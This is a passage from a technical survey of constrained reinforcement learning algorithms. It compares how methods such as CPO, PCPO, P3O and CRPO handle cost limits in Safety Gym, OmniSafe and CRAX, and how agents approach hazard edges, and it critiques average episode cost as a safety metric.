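Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) splits CPO's update into two steps. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark paper, explains that PCPO first takes the best trust-region step for reward, ignoring cost, and then, if the result breaks the limit, projects the policy back to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. On the map, an agent at a cost of 20 would step northeast to 27.1 and then move due west to the line. It lands on the limit, as CPO does, but gains 1.21 in reward instead of 1.37. From a cost of 40, the projection would bring it back to 25, outside the circle within which CPO can only reach 30. PCPO therefore needs no recovery step, but it may rely on the straight-line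 prediction over a distance where that prediction is poor.

First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) avoids the matrix H, which takes a lot of computation to work with. It starts from a formula for the ideal new policy, which multiplies the current probability of each action by exp((A_R − λA_C)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A_R and A_C are the action's reward and cost scores, and β controls how far the policy may move. With λ = 1 and β = 1.5, an action with a reward score of 1 and a cost score of 0.5 becomes about 40 percent more likely before rescaling. With a cost score of 2, it becomes about half as likely. FOCOPS then trains the network to approximate this ideal policy. Like PPO-Lagrangian, it adjusts λ gradually according to past violations, so its cost should also settle near the limit.

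Constrained Update Projection (CUP) also improves reward first and corrects for cost second. The second stage adjusts the policy to lower predicted cost while keeping it close to the improved one, and a multiplier sets the balance between the two. Both stages use ordinary gradient steps, so CUP doesn't need the matrix H either. As in PPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier's update makes the limit a setpoint. PCPO's projection targets the limit directly, whereas CUP's correction can undershoot or overshoot it if the multiplier is wrong. In OmniSafe's results, CUP had the highest average navigation cost of the ten algorithms.

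### Later implementations

CPO's excess on navigation tasks, which also appears in OmniSafe's results and in Ji and colleagues' comparison, has survived several rewrites of the code. Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar result. These are their final costs in Safety Gym with a limit of 25:

| Task | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS |
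|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 89.4 | 24.4 | 24.8 |
| Car Goal | 52.2 | 60.2 | 22.6 |
| Point Button | 56.6 | 58.3 | 22.5 |
| Car Button | 154.6 | 277.3 | 20.9 |

Some of these averages are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for CPO on Point Goal extends 65 on either side of the mean. PCPO's one success came with a low reward, 3.1 on Point Goal compared with 22.8 for FOCOPS.

On four simpler tasks, two running tasks with speed limits and two circle tasks, CPO finished within the limit every time. Its costs on the running tasks were 101.1 and 19.7, against limits of 103.12 and 20.14. CPO's approximations may work better on these simpler tasks because a small change in the policy changes a runner's speed smoothly, whereas in a cluttered arena it can send the robot through a hazard it used to miss.

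FOCOPS looks much better here than in OmniSafe, where it exceeded the limit on seven of eight navigation tasks. Its average cost therefore depends more on the implementation than CPO's tendency to finish above the limit does.

### A fixed charge on every unsafe step

The simplest penalty method subtracts a constant times the cost from the reward and trains an ordinary agent on the result. In CRAX this is PPOCost, with a constant of 1. The penalty applies from the first unsafe step, so unlike CPO it keeps pushing the agent toward lower cost even when the cost is below 25. But the method doesn't use the limit d, and the agent stops taking unsafe steps when the next one would gain less reward than the penalty subtracts.

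Where that happens depends on the task. Using the same penalty weight throughout, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPOCost's final cost on Point Goal was 10.2 at the easiest level, 50.2 at the middle level and 87.5 at the hardest. At the easiest level of other tasks, it ranged from 1.0 on Humanoid Velocity to 150.8 on Point Push.

A designer could tune the penalty constant for each task, but small errors can change the average cost considerably. For the shortcut robot with diminishing returns, whose reward is 10 + 15p − 10p², a penalty of 0.1 per unsafe step leads to an average cost of 25. A penalty of 0.08 leads to 35, and 0.12 leads to 15. With the original straight-line reward, as shown earlier, the cost drops from 100 to zero as the penalty rises past 0.1. Achiam and colleagues saw a result similar to this sudden drop on Ant-Circle. With a penalty of 1, the robot incurred very high costs,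 and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

### P3O charges only above the limit

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) brings the limit back into the objective. In simplified form, it maximizes

J_R(π) − κ max(0, J_C(π) − d)

where κ is the penalty factor. Below the limit the second term is zero, and so is its slope. A small increase in cost changes nothing except the reward, so if unsafe steps earn reward, the agent takes more of them.

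For the original shortcut robot, the objective is 10 + 10p − κ max(0, 100p − 25). Below p = 0.25, it rises by 10 per unit of p, whatever the value of κ. Above p = 0.25, its slope is 10 − 100κ. If κ is 0.05, the objective keeps rising and the robot always takes the shortcut. If κ is above 0.1, which is λ* for this robot, the objective peaks exactly at the limit. Raising κ to 1 or 100 makes the drop beyond the limit steeper but doesn't move the peak, so a designer can't create a margin by making the penalty harsher.

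Dai and colleagues point out that this makes κ hard to choose, because it has to exceed the unknown λ*, but a larger κ magnifies errors in the estimated cost.

Those errors can create a margin by accident. Suppose the robot measures its cost over 30 episodes and κ is 1. When a batch's measured average is above 25, the penalty pushes p down nine times as hard as reward pushes it up in the other batches. The two balance when one batch in ten is measured above the limit, which happens at a true average cost of about 16. Larger batches reduce the noise, so the true average moves back toward 25. The margin depends on the batch size and the penalty factor, not on how dangerous the hazards are.

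CRAX's version of P3O multiplies κ by 1.1 or 0.9 as it trains. If κ grows after each violation and shrinks otherwise, the changes cancel out when slightly more than half of the batches exceed the limit. That would remove most of the accidental margin and make P3O behave more like a Lagrangian method. P3O's final costs on CRAX's navigation tasks are mostly close to 25, which is consistent with this.

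κ adjusts slowly, taking 49 increases to pass 1 from its starting value of 0.01. Tomilin and colleagues compared violations during training for P3O, PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS at the easiest level. P3O had the most violations on every task except Point Circle, and on Humanoid Velocity it exceeded the budget of 25 by more than 25 on average. It also learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. The weak early penalty probably contributed to both results, although Tomilin and colleagues didn't isolate its effect.

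In Dai and colleagues' Safety Gym tests, P3O's final cost was between 15.3 and 24.5 on the four navigation tasks, within the limit on each. In OmniSafe, it exceeded the limit on all eight tasks. A method whose result depends on the penalty factor can easily look safe in one library and unsafe in another.

### CRPO switches between reward and cost

Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO) updates the policy to increase reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and to reduce cost when it isn't, with no penalty weight on cost. A tolerance can shift the point where it switches, but Tomilin and colleagues set the tolerance to zero.

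CRPO is therefore an ordinary reward-maximizing algorithm while its measured cost is within the limit. The shortcut robot would raise p until a batch's cost measured above 25, lower it until a batch's cost measured below 25, and repeat. If the reward and cost steps are equally large, its average cost stays near the limit. If the cost steps are larger, it spends more time below the limit, for much the same reason as P3O with a large κ.

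The cost steps resemble CPO's recovery step, but CRPO uses them after any violation, however small. As the map example shows, CPO at a cost of 30 can still find a step that lowers cost and raises reward, while CRPO would miss that gain in reward. But CRPO needs no multiplier, no matrix H and no estimate of λ*. On CRAX's four navigation and reaching tasks, eleven of CRPO's twelve final costs were within two units of 25.

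### Methods that respond before the limit

A penalty can take effect below the limit and still let the agent reach it. Dai and colleagues' method, APPO, is an augmented Lagrangian, so a quadratic penalty of strength σ adds σ(J_C − d) to the multiplier λ. The effective multiplier becomes positive once the cost J_C comes within λ/σ of the limit d. For the shortcut robot, with λ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, it becomes positive at a cost of 15. It rises to 0.05 at a cost of 20 and 0.1 at the limit of 25, where the robot's cost stops increasing.

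The early start gives the penalty time to build up before a violation, which reduces overshoot but doesn't create a lasting margin. Dai and colleagues trained APPO on an Ant running task with cost limits of 60, 103.12 and 140, and its cost converged to the limit each time. They present this as a strength, because using the full budget leaves the agent more policies to choose from.

Two recent trust-region methods change how the policy approaches the limit. Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO) builds the limit into its measure of distance, so that policies near the limit count as farther away. Its steps toward the limit therefore shrink as the agent gets closer, whereas CPO takes full-sized steps until it reaches the limit. Central-path PPO (C3PO) applies a related idea to PPO. It is designed to keep the policy near a curve that runs through the interior of the permitted region to the best permitted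 policy, instead of reaching the limit early and moving along it. If the limit binds, that curve still ends at the limit, so a well-trained agent would use nearly its whole budget under either method.

A lasting margin requires a different constraint. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps CPO's way of predicting reward and cost from the current policy's experience. Its name refers to Cantelli's inequality, which uses a quantity's standard deviation to limit how often it can exceed its average by a given amount. Suppose a designer wants at most 10 percent of episodes to cost more than 25, and the standard deviation is 5. The inequality guarantees this if the average is 10 or less. A trust-region update under that constraint would still land on the boundary, but at an average cost of 10. The boundary would move closer to 25 as the standard deviation fell.

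## Hazards and speed limits that cost nothing until they are crossed

The algorithms described so far respond to the cost signal, which is as low just outside a hazard as on the far side of the arena, so none of them directly trains the robot to stay farther away. In some tasks, the reward also encourages the agent to move toward the hazard edge. There is little direct evidence on whether trained agents actually travel along these edges.

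### What the code charges for

Safety Gym's source file *engine.py* turns off collisions for hazards, so the simulator must calculate from the robot's position whether the robot is inside one. The file's distance function measures from a single point, the position of the robot's body, and ignores the robot's width. OmniSafe's wrapper code for Safety-Gymnasium also reads the robot's location as a single position.

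A robot can therefore extend over the edge of a hazard without incurring a cost. Suppose a round robot has a radius of 0.1 and the hazard has a radius of 0.2. When the robot's center is just outside the rim, about 45 percent of its body is over the hazard, and the cost is still zero. The four-legged Doggo could stand with its front feet in a hazard at no cost. With pillars and vases, contact by any part of the robot's body incurs a cost.

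Some newer tasks check more of the body. In CRAX's Walker Pathway, the cost depends on how far the walker's feet land inside a hazard. In Reacher Reach, the simulator checks points along both segments of the robot's arm.

The default 0/1 setting in *engine.py* also replaces the file's graded costs with 0 or 1, including a cost proportional to the speed of a vase that the robot has knocked. It would do the same to a cost that grew with depth inside a hazard.

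Once the robot is inside a hazard, the cost depends only on how many steps it spends there. At 0.04 units per step, it takes 10 steps to cross a hazard of radius 0.2 through the center and about 9 steps to cross halfway between the center and the rim, so avoiding the middle reduces the cost very little. Driving twice as fast halves the cost of either route, although a real danger zone might well be more dangerous at speed.

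### Costs that grow with depth

Several CRAX tasks use graded costs instead. For a robot at distance x from the center of a hazard with radius r, the main options are

binary cost = 1 if x ≤ r, and 0 otherwise

depth cost = max(0, 1 − x/r)

squared depth cost = max(0, 1 − x/r)²

For speed, the graded version is a hinge cost, max(0, v − v_lim), which rises in proportion to the excess over the speed limit v_lim. Designers can multiply any of these costs by a constant, which is 1 in the examples below.

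The next table gives the cost of one step near a hazard of radius 0.2. The last column shows a binary cost that starts at a radius of 0.3.

| Distance from center | Binary | Depth | Squared depth | Binary, radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.19 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tomilin and colleagues call the depth cost a "proximity" cost, but it is zero everywhere outside the hazard. Of the four costs in the table, only the enlarged binary one gives a robot at 0.21 an incentive to move away.

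Graded costs could even bring robots closer to a hazard, from just outside the rim to just inside it, because shallow entries add little to the total cost. With a binary cost and a limit of 25, a robot can stay just inside the rim, 0.19 from the center, for 25 steps. With the depth cost, it can stay there for 500 steps. With the squared cost, it could stay there for a whole episode of 1,000 steps and incur a cost of only 2.5.

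A graded cost is an improvement if the danger grows with depth, because it encourages the robot to use its budget on the least harmful violations. The binary cost is more accurate when crossing the edge itself does the harm, as at the top of a stairwell.

### Following the wall in the Circle task

In the Circle task, staying close to the edge is the intended solution. Ji and colleagues state that the best path within the constraint runs straight along the walls that cut off the ring's left and right sides.

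They also give the formulas. If the robot is at (x, y) with velocity (v_x, v_y), and the target circle has radius r_0, then

reward = (x v_y − y v_x) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − r_0|)

cost = 1 if |x| > x_lim, and 0 otherwise

The numerator grows with the robot's speed around the center and its distance from it. The denominator reduces the reward when the robot is away from the target circle. If the robot runs along the right-hand wall, x stays at x_lim, and the numerator is x_lim times its speed.

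Moving inward from the wall lowers the reward's numerator and raises its denominator. The default target radius in *engine.py* is 1.5, and CRAX's easiest level puts the walls at 1.125. With these values, a robot running right along the wall earns a reward of 0.82 per unit of speed at the wall's midpoint, while one that stays 0.1 units away earns 0.69, or 15 percent less. Neither robot incurs any cost, so keeping a margin reduces the reward without reducing the cost.

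The incentive to stay close to the boundary is much weaker in the Goal task. Suppose the robot and the goal are two units apart, with a hazard of radius 0.2 halfway between them. The shortest route that avoids the hazard follows part of its rim and is 2.04 units long. If the robot stays 0.1 units away from the rim, the route is 2.09 units long, an increase of about 2.5 percent. Skirting the rim still shortens the route, but by so little that an imperfectly trained agent could easily fail to learn to do it.

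### Running just below the speed limit

The Velocity tasks also have an edge, at the speed where cost begins. They provide the best indication that an agent can be far below the cost limit while close to the hazard edge. None of the benchmark tables lists the agents' speeds, so the estimate below is inferred from their rewards.

In the standard HalfCheetah environment, the reward at each step is the robot's forward speed minus a small penalty for motor effort. Over 1,000 steps, the total reward can't exceed 1,000 times the average speed. OmniSafe's PPOLag agent had a total reward of 2,946, which implies an average speed of at least 2.946 meters per second if Safety-Gymnasium uses the same reward.

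Tomilin and colleagues list a speed limit of 3.21 meters per second for the easiest HalfCheetah level in CRAX, whose Velocity tasks are derived from Safety-Gymnasium's. If Safety-Gymnasium has the same limit, the agent's average speed was at least 92 percent of it. Yet its episode cost was 3.4, or 14 percent of the cost limit of 25.

The 3.21 figure is plausible for Safety-Gymnasium, which sets each speed limit at half the top speed of an unconstrained agent. OmniSafe's PPO agent earned a reward of 6,922, so it averaged at least 6.9 meters per second, and half of that is about 3.5. Even if the limit were 3.5, the PPOLag agent would have averaged at least 84 percent of it.

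Other results mostly fit the estimate. None of the 16 constrained algorithms in OmniSafe's table earned more than 2,965 on HalfCheetah. An agent running exactly at the speed limit would earn 3,210 if there were no penalty for effort. SafePO's version of PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,025 at a cost of 0.00, so it would have averaged at least 94 percent of the speed limit without exceeding it in the tests.

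SafePO's CPPO-PID result on HalfCheetah, a reward of 3,337 at a cost of 1.09, doesn't fit the same assumptions. They imply that the agent's average speed was above the limit even though it exceeded the limit in only about one step per episode, which is impossible in practice. The run may have used a different speed limit, or the table may contain an error. Either possibility makes the HalfCheetah estimate less certain.

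The Hopper results are similar. The standard Hopper reward includes a bonus of 1 per step for staying upright, so over a 1,000-step episode an agent can't earn more than 1,000 plus 1,000 times its average speed. In OmniSafe, CUP, CPO and CPPOPID all earned between 1,713 and 1,716, which implies an average speed of at least 0.71 meters per second, close to the CRAX limit of 0.74. Their costs were 7.5, 13.4 and 9.0, respectively, all well below the cost limit of 25.

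The small gap below the speed limit may leave room for normal variation in a running gait. If HalfCheetah's speed followed a bell curve around an average of 2.95 meters per second and exceeded the limit of 3.21 in 3.4 steps out of 1,000, the standard deviation would be about 0.1. Using the full budget of 25 unsafe steps would let the robot raise its average speed to about 3.02. That would add roughly 70 to its reward, or 2.4 percent, which is close to the earlier estimate of 3 percent.

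A hinge cost would change the best strategy. The binary cost lets the agent exceed the speed limit by any amount for 25 steps. Under a hinge cost with the same cost limit, the agent could run 0.025 meters per second too fast for the whole episode. The best permitted policy would probably stay slightly above the speed limit throughout, since a small violation would add little cost per step and a brief sprint would add much more.

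### Plotted paths and missing distances

Tomilin and colleagues plotted the paths of two agents through CRAX's arenas, one trained with plain PPO and one with CRPO. On the easiest level of Point Goal, the PPO agent drove straight through hazards between goals and reached 33 goals in one episode. The CRPO agent went around most of the hazards and still reached 31, so the detours lost it few goals, as the Goal example above suggests they should.

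On the hardest level of Point Circle, PPO spent the entire episode outside the boundary, circling at the target radius. CRPO followed a tighter loop inside the boundary and briefly grazed one hazard. The robot may have been following the hazard's edge and drifted slightly inward, but a deliberate small shortcut or an ordinary steering error would explain the graze equally well.

These plots cover one episode per agent on each task, and Tomilin and colleagues don't report how far the paths stayed from the hazards. CRAX uses the depth cost for its round hazards, so the CRPO agent's behavior may not carry over to Safety Gym's hazards, which have a binary cost.

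The main result tables for Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium, OmniSafe and CRAX list reward and cost but not distances to hazards. For navigation tasks other than Circle, the argument that agents follow edges is therefore based mostly on incentives and a few plotted paths.

Researchers could easily test for boundary-hugging directly by recording the distance from the robot to the edge of the nearest hazard at every step, since the simulators already track both positions. If constrained agents hugged hazard edges, they would spend far more time just outside them than slightly farther away. Any robot in a cluttered arena passes close to some hazards by chance, so comparing these distances with those for plain PPO would show how much of the pattern came from the constraint.

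### Why a robot might keep its distance anyway

Several features of training could create a margin that the cost function doesn't require. The most obvious is random variation in the robot's actions. Safety Gym can add noise to the actions, but *engine.py* sets it to zero by default. PPO and similar algorithms still introduce randomness during training because they sample actions from a distribution.

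Suppose a robot spends 200 steps per episode traveling alongside hazards, and its sideways position is normally distributed around its intended path with a standard deviation of 0.02 units. If it aims exactly at the rims, it will be inside a hazard for half of those steps, for a cost of 100. To reduce the cost to 25, it has to aim about 0.023 units outside the rims, and to reduce it to 5, about 0.039 units.

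In this example, a lower cost limit keeps the robot farther from the hazards, although it doesn't move the hazard edge. The added margin is small and depends on the noise in the robot's actions. A policy's actions usually become less random as training continues, so the robot could move closer to the edge without raising its cost. If the designer removes the remaining noise after training, the robot might keep the same path and record fewer violations, but its average distance from the hazards wouldn't increase.

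Coarse sensors might also make a robot more cautious. The lidar in Safety-Gymnasium divides the surroundings into 16 directions, each covering 22.5 degrees, and has a range of 3 units. If several hazards lie in the same direction, it registers only the nearest. At the limit of its range, each direction covers a strip about 1.2 units wide, so the readings show the gaps between distant hazards only roughly. At 0.3 units, the strip is about 0.12 units wide, and the reading also gives the hazard's distance. This coarseness is therefore more likely to affect the robot's route than how closely it can follow a rim.

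A robot heading straight for a hazard has to brake or turn before it reaches the rim, and the faster it is moving, the earlier it has to start. But a robot moving parallel to the rim doesn't need to stop, so momentum alone gives it little reason to keep away. Reachability methods address the braking problem by estimating whether the robot can still avoid a violation.

The cost critic, the neural network that predicts future cost, can also discourage risky approaches before any violation occurs. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe step ten steps away still counts for about 90 percent of its full cost, so an action that sends the robot toward a hazard gets a higher predicted cost while the robot is still outside it.

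However, the cost critic predicts the future cost of following the current policy. If that policy reliably turns away at the last moment, an accurate critic will predict zero cost right up to the hazard's edge, and the penalty for approaching will disappear. An inaccurate critic may smooth out the jump in cost at the edge, predicting too much just outside the hazard and too little just inside. The overestimate would discourage a robot from approaching, but the underestimate would weaken the penalty for shallow entries.

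### Charging for the space around a hazard

A designer who wants a reliable margin can impose a cost before the robot reaches the hazard. He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, arrived at this approach while trying to eliminate violations in Safety Gym. With the usual binary cost, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both reduced their average cost to about 0.5 when the limit was 0.5, but neither reached zero when the limit was zero.

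Setting the limit below zero didn't help PPO-Lagrangian. With a limit of −1, CPO had no violations but lost a great deal of reward. These results led He and colleagues to turn to the shape of the cost. A binary cost gives the agent no signal until it has crossed the edge, which is the same weakness as that of a reward given only when a task is complete.

They first tried charging for every movement toward a hazard:

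c_t = max(0, D_{t−1} − D_t)

where D_t is the robot's distance from the nearest hazard at step t. With this cost, CPO quickly stopped violating the constraint, but its reward suffered. PPO-Lagrangian ended with almost no violations and a satisfactory reward.

This formula penalizes moving toward a hazard rather than being close to one. A robot is penalized for approaching a hazard that is still two units away, although it may be in no danger. This probably explains the drop in violations, but a robot already next to a hazard can still circle the rim at a constant distance without penalty.

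He and colleagues then automated the search for a better cost. They began with 50 small, randomly generated neural networks that each computed an extra cost from the robot's lidar readings. They trained a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent with each network, kept the 10% of networks with the fewest violations, and randomly altered those to produce the next generation. When more than 10% led to zero violations, they kept the ones with the highest reward.

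The network they finally selected assigned a cost to being next to a hazard as well as inside it. When they added this to the ordinary cost and set the limit to zero, both algorithms reached zero violations with the Point robot on Goal and Push tasks with either hazards or pillars, but earned less reward than with the ordinary cost alone. The network also worked with the Car robot. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, but CPO earned no meaningful reward with or without the added cost.

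He and colleagues also tried hand-set margins from 1.25x to 3x with PPO-Lagrangian. The 3x margin led to zero violations, but the agent earned much less reward than with the learned penalty. A hand-set margin also requires the robot's exact distance from the hazard at every step, whereas the learned penalty needs only lidar readings.

Even with a limit of zero, neither algorithm brought the combined cost to zero. The agents stayed out of the hazards but kept incurring the extra cost, which applies beside hazards, so they were probably still passing fairly close. He and colleagues counted violations but did not measure distances, so exactly how close the agents came is unknown.

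## What average episode cost shows and hides

Most of the published results rest on one number, the average episode cost. It works well for judging whether an agent has settled at the cost limit, but it is a poor guide to how bad the worst episodes are, what happened during training, how long the robot stays in a hazard at a time, and how close it comes to the hazards it avoids.

### What the average does show

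A table of raw costs makes it easy to see when an agent has settled at the limit. With a limit of 25, an agent averaging 24.9 is almost exactly at the limit, while one averaging 3.4 is far below it. The average also gives the expected total, so 1,000 episodes at an average of 25 would contain about 25,000 unsafe steps.

Average episode cost limits how common very bad episodes can be. Because cost can't be negative, the share of episodes with a cost of at least a is at most the average divided by a (Markov's inequality). With an average of 25, at most a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more, and at most one in 40 can reach the maximum of 1,000. These limits are loose, since an agent could spend one episode in 40 entirely inside hazards and still satisfy the constraint if it had no other unsafe steps.

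### Spread between episodes

Four episodes with a cost of 25 each have an average cost of 25, and so do three episodes with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 100. The shortcut robot's best permitted policy produces the second pattern.

OmniSafe reports a deviation beside each average, such as 21.72 ± 32.06 for PPOLag on CarGoal1, but the results table doesn't define it. If the deviation is across agents trained from five seeds, some of those agents are much less safe than others. It could also be across individual episodes, in which case one agent may be safe in one layout and unsafe in the next. A caption elsewhere on the page, for the unconstrained algorithms, describes ten evaluations across several seeds.

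The standard deviation of n numbers that can't be negative is at most √n times their mean, a limit reached when all but one are zero. For five seed averages, that is 2.24 times the mean. FOCOPS has an average cost of 31.66 ± 93.51 on CarGoal1, so its deviation is 2.95 times the mean. PPOSimmerPID, a state-augmentation method, has 12.36 ± 43.39 on PointGoal2, a ratio of 3.51, which requires at least 13 values. Both deviations must therefore include individual episodes, probably the 50 that the rounding of the averages suggests.

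The spread between single episodes doesn't explain every deviation in the table. CPO's average cost on CarGoal2 is 32.66 ± 3.31. Even if unsafe steps occurred independently at random, the standard deviation between single episodes would be about 5.6, and unsafe steps come in runs, which makes it larger. A deviation of 3.31 looks much more like the spread between seed averages. On the navigation tasks, the deviations are 0.94 to 2.97 times the average for PPOLag, P3O, FOCOPS and CUP, but 0.10 to 0.91 times the average for CPO, PCPO, RCPO and TRPOLag. The table probably mixes the two measures, so comparing deviations across its columns is unreliable.

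PPOLag belongs to the group with wide deviations, so the deviation in its entry of 21.72 ± 32.06 most likely describes variation between episodes. If so, a deviation larger than the average means that many episodes have low costs and some have high ones. For example, 31 percent of episodes could have a cost of 69 and the rest a cost of zero. The standard error over 50 episodes would be about 4.5, which puts the true average anywhere from roughly 13 to 31, and the range would be wider if episodes from the same agent resemble each other. The true average could therefore exceed the cost limit even though the reported average is below it.

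The average cost of the worst episodes gives a clearer picture. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, report the average over the worst half of episodes, a version of conditional value at risk. Some algorithms constrain this kind of tail average directly, including WCSAC, a variant of SACLag. The overall average lies midway between the averages of the two halves, so the better half follows by subtraction. These are the costs on PointGoal1 with a limit of 25:

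| Algorithm | All episodes | Worst half | Better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPOLag | 27.1 | 49.0 | 5.1 |
| WCSAC | 42.0 | 73.1 | 10.9 |
| CPO | 42.6 | 85.2 | 0 |
| SACLag | 57.1 | 83.0 | 31.1 |

CPO averages over 14 fewer unsafe steps per episode than SACLag because the better half of its episodes had zero cost. Its worst half had a slightly higher cost than SACLag's. The exact figures are uncertain, since there were only ten test episodes for each of three seeds, but they show how easily a ranking by average cost can differ from a ranking by the worst episodes.

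### Spread between trained agents

Two agents trained with the same algorithm and settings but different seeds can also have different average costs. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight CRAX tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval, averaged over reward and cost, extended about 90 percent either side of the mean with two seeds, about 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. Further seeds narrowed it much less.

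If cost alone varied like this combined figure, a three-seed average of 25 would be compatible with a true average from 15 to 35. Ray et al. and Eckel et al. both used three seeds. A small sample can also give a misleadingly narrow interval. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

The number of seeds needed depends on the task. With ten seeds, Tomilin and colleagues found intervals of about 5 percent on Point Goal and Point Circle, but about 30 percent on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, where some runs learn nothing useful.

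More seeds reduce the uncertainty about an algorithm's average cost, but they don't make the agents more alike. For ten roughly normally distributed results, the standard deviation between agents is about 1.4 times the half-width of the interval. An average cost of 25, plus or minus 30 percent, would mean that agents typically differ from the average by about 10 unsafe steps. Someone who deploys a single agent needs to know that agent's cost, and the algorithm's average is only a rough prediction of it.

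### Violations during training

A final average leaves out everything that happened during training. Ray and colleagues cover this period with a cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the total number of steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, a rate of 0.025 means that training episodes averaged exactly the limit. They prefer the rate to a raw total because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, although in a very long run, high costs at the start may barely raise the rate. They also want the rate to cover all of the agent's experience, because separate tests would leave out the harm done while exploring. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate was 24.5 percent of PPO's, and CPO's was 64.6 percent.

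The cost rate does not show oscillation. It is 0.025 for the undamped shortcut robot, whose average cost swings between 15 and 35, and also for a robot whose average cost stays at 25.

CRAX's cumulative violation counts only the excess:

CumViol = (average over training of max(0, J_C − d)) / d

This measure resembles the summed violations in the PID experiments, but dividing by the limit d and by the length of training makes it easier to compare across tasks. A value of 0.5 means that the excess over the limit averaged half of d across the whole run. The steady robot scores zero and the oscillating one about 0.13.

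On Humanoid Velocity, this measure captured violations that the final averages didn't show. Tomilin and colleagues compared PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS, which all finished within the limit, at costs of 12.0, 14.3, 19.3 and 3.1. All but FOCOPS exceeded it during training. P3O's average excess was more than the full budget, so it did worse than an agent with a cost of 50 throughout the run. FOCOPS had barely learned to run, earning a reward of 228 against 2,443 for PPOLag.

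Cumulative violation can also miss unsafe episodes, because each J_C is an average over episodes. A robot that takes its 100-step shortcut in exactly a quarter of episodes scores zero. Noise can also raise the score, because the formula counts measurements above the cost limit and ignores those below it. If the shortcut robot's true average stayed at 25 and each measurement came from 30 episodes, noise alone would produce a score of about 0.13, the same as the real oscillation. With 128 episodes per measurement, the score would fall to about 0.06.

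### Plotting every episode

A plot of every training episode's cost would show both kinds of spread. OmniSafe's *Case Study* comes close by showing cost distributions, using five seeds, four tasks and runs of 10 million steps for each comparison. It considers the largest violation and how often cost stays below the limit. PPOLag had many episodes above the limit, some with very high costs, and CPPOPID's highest costs were markedly lower.

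However, the plots leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which removes the extremes that one of the two measures is meant to capture. Suppose 99 episodes in 100 have a cost of 15 and the other has a cost of 1,000. The average is 24.85, the standard deviation is about 98, and the cutoff is near 319. The filter would delete the 1,000-cost episode, which accounts for 40 percent of the total cost, and the plot would show a cost of 15 for every episode. Whenever episodes have just two possible costs, the filter deletes the higher one if it occurs in fewer than one episode in ten.

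Trimming may have affected the conclusions. The OmniSafe case study describes P3O as safer than PPOLag because less of its distribution lies above the limit. Yet in OmniSafe's table of final results, P3O had a higher average cost than PPOLag on both the navigation and the velocity tasks. Its cost on PointGoal2 was 65.84 ± 195.76, which is consistent with one episode in ten costing about 650 and the rest zero. Trimming may well have removed such high-cost episodes. The case study and the table could also differ because the case study covers all of training and only a few tasks.

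### One long visit or many short ones

Episode cost doesn't distinguish one long visit to a hazard from many short ones with the same total. Eckel and colleagues argue that the long visit is usually more harmful, and propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. In a 1,000-step episode, one 25-step visit gives 0.025, while 25 separate unsafe steps give 0.001. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes, then average the worst 10 percent of these values over a third of training.

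One test of EMCC (expected maximum consecutive cost steps) used Circle2D, a small environment in which an agent tries to get near the center of a forbidden circle. Episodes last 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, which means their longest runs of unsafe steps lasted about 10 and 25 steps. WCSAC's finished policy still had almost no violations, with a final cost of 0.01, compared with 8.28 for CPO.

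EMCC can't replace total cost because it measures only the longest run of unsafe steps. On the second-hardest level, TRPOLag had a low EMCC of 0.18 late in training, or nine consecutive steps, and a final cost of 9.00. The agent drove straight through the forbidden region every time. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

Their comparison on the PointCircle1 task is less convincing. They judge SACLag's exploration safer than TRPOLag's because its EMCC was lower throughout, although SACLag was unsafe in 33 percent of training steps and TRPOLag in 17 percent. Whether longer visits are worse than twice as many unsafe steps depends on the hazard. The comparison also favors SACLag because its batches contained one episode and TRPOLag's contained 20, and the highest of 20 values will usually be larger than a single value. The same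 bias works against CPO in the comparison with WCSAC, so CPO's lower EMCC there is stronger evidence.

Dividing cost by episode length also corrects for episodes that end early. A Hopper that falls over ends its episode, so it has less time to accumulate cost. Early in training, TRPOLag had lower episode costs than SAC-LB, which uses a smoothed barrier in place of a Lagrange multiplier, but its episodes were also much shorter. TRPOLag's EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76 for SAC-LB.

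A similar problem affects methods that end an episode once its cost reaches the limit. In 10 of these methods' 16 navigation results in OmniSafe, the average cost is exactly 25.00. Ji and colleagues explain in a footnote that the stopping rule produces this match with the limit, which could be mistaken for perfect tracking. Without the episode lengths, readers can't tell whether the agent was unsafe in 25 steps out of 900 or 25 out of 100.

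### Distance that no total records

Cost rate, cumulative violation and EMCC are all calculated from the cost signal, so none of them changes when a robot passes one centimeter from a hazard instead of one meter. On the second level of Circle2D, for example, SAC-LB finished with an average cost of 0.50 against a limit of 5, and Eckel and colleagues describe its policy as walking along the safe boundary. From the cost alone, a reader would likely think the agent keeps well away from danger.

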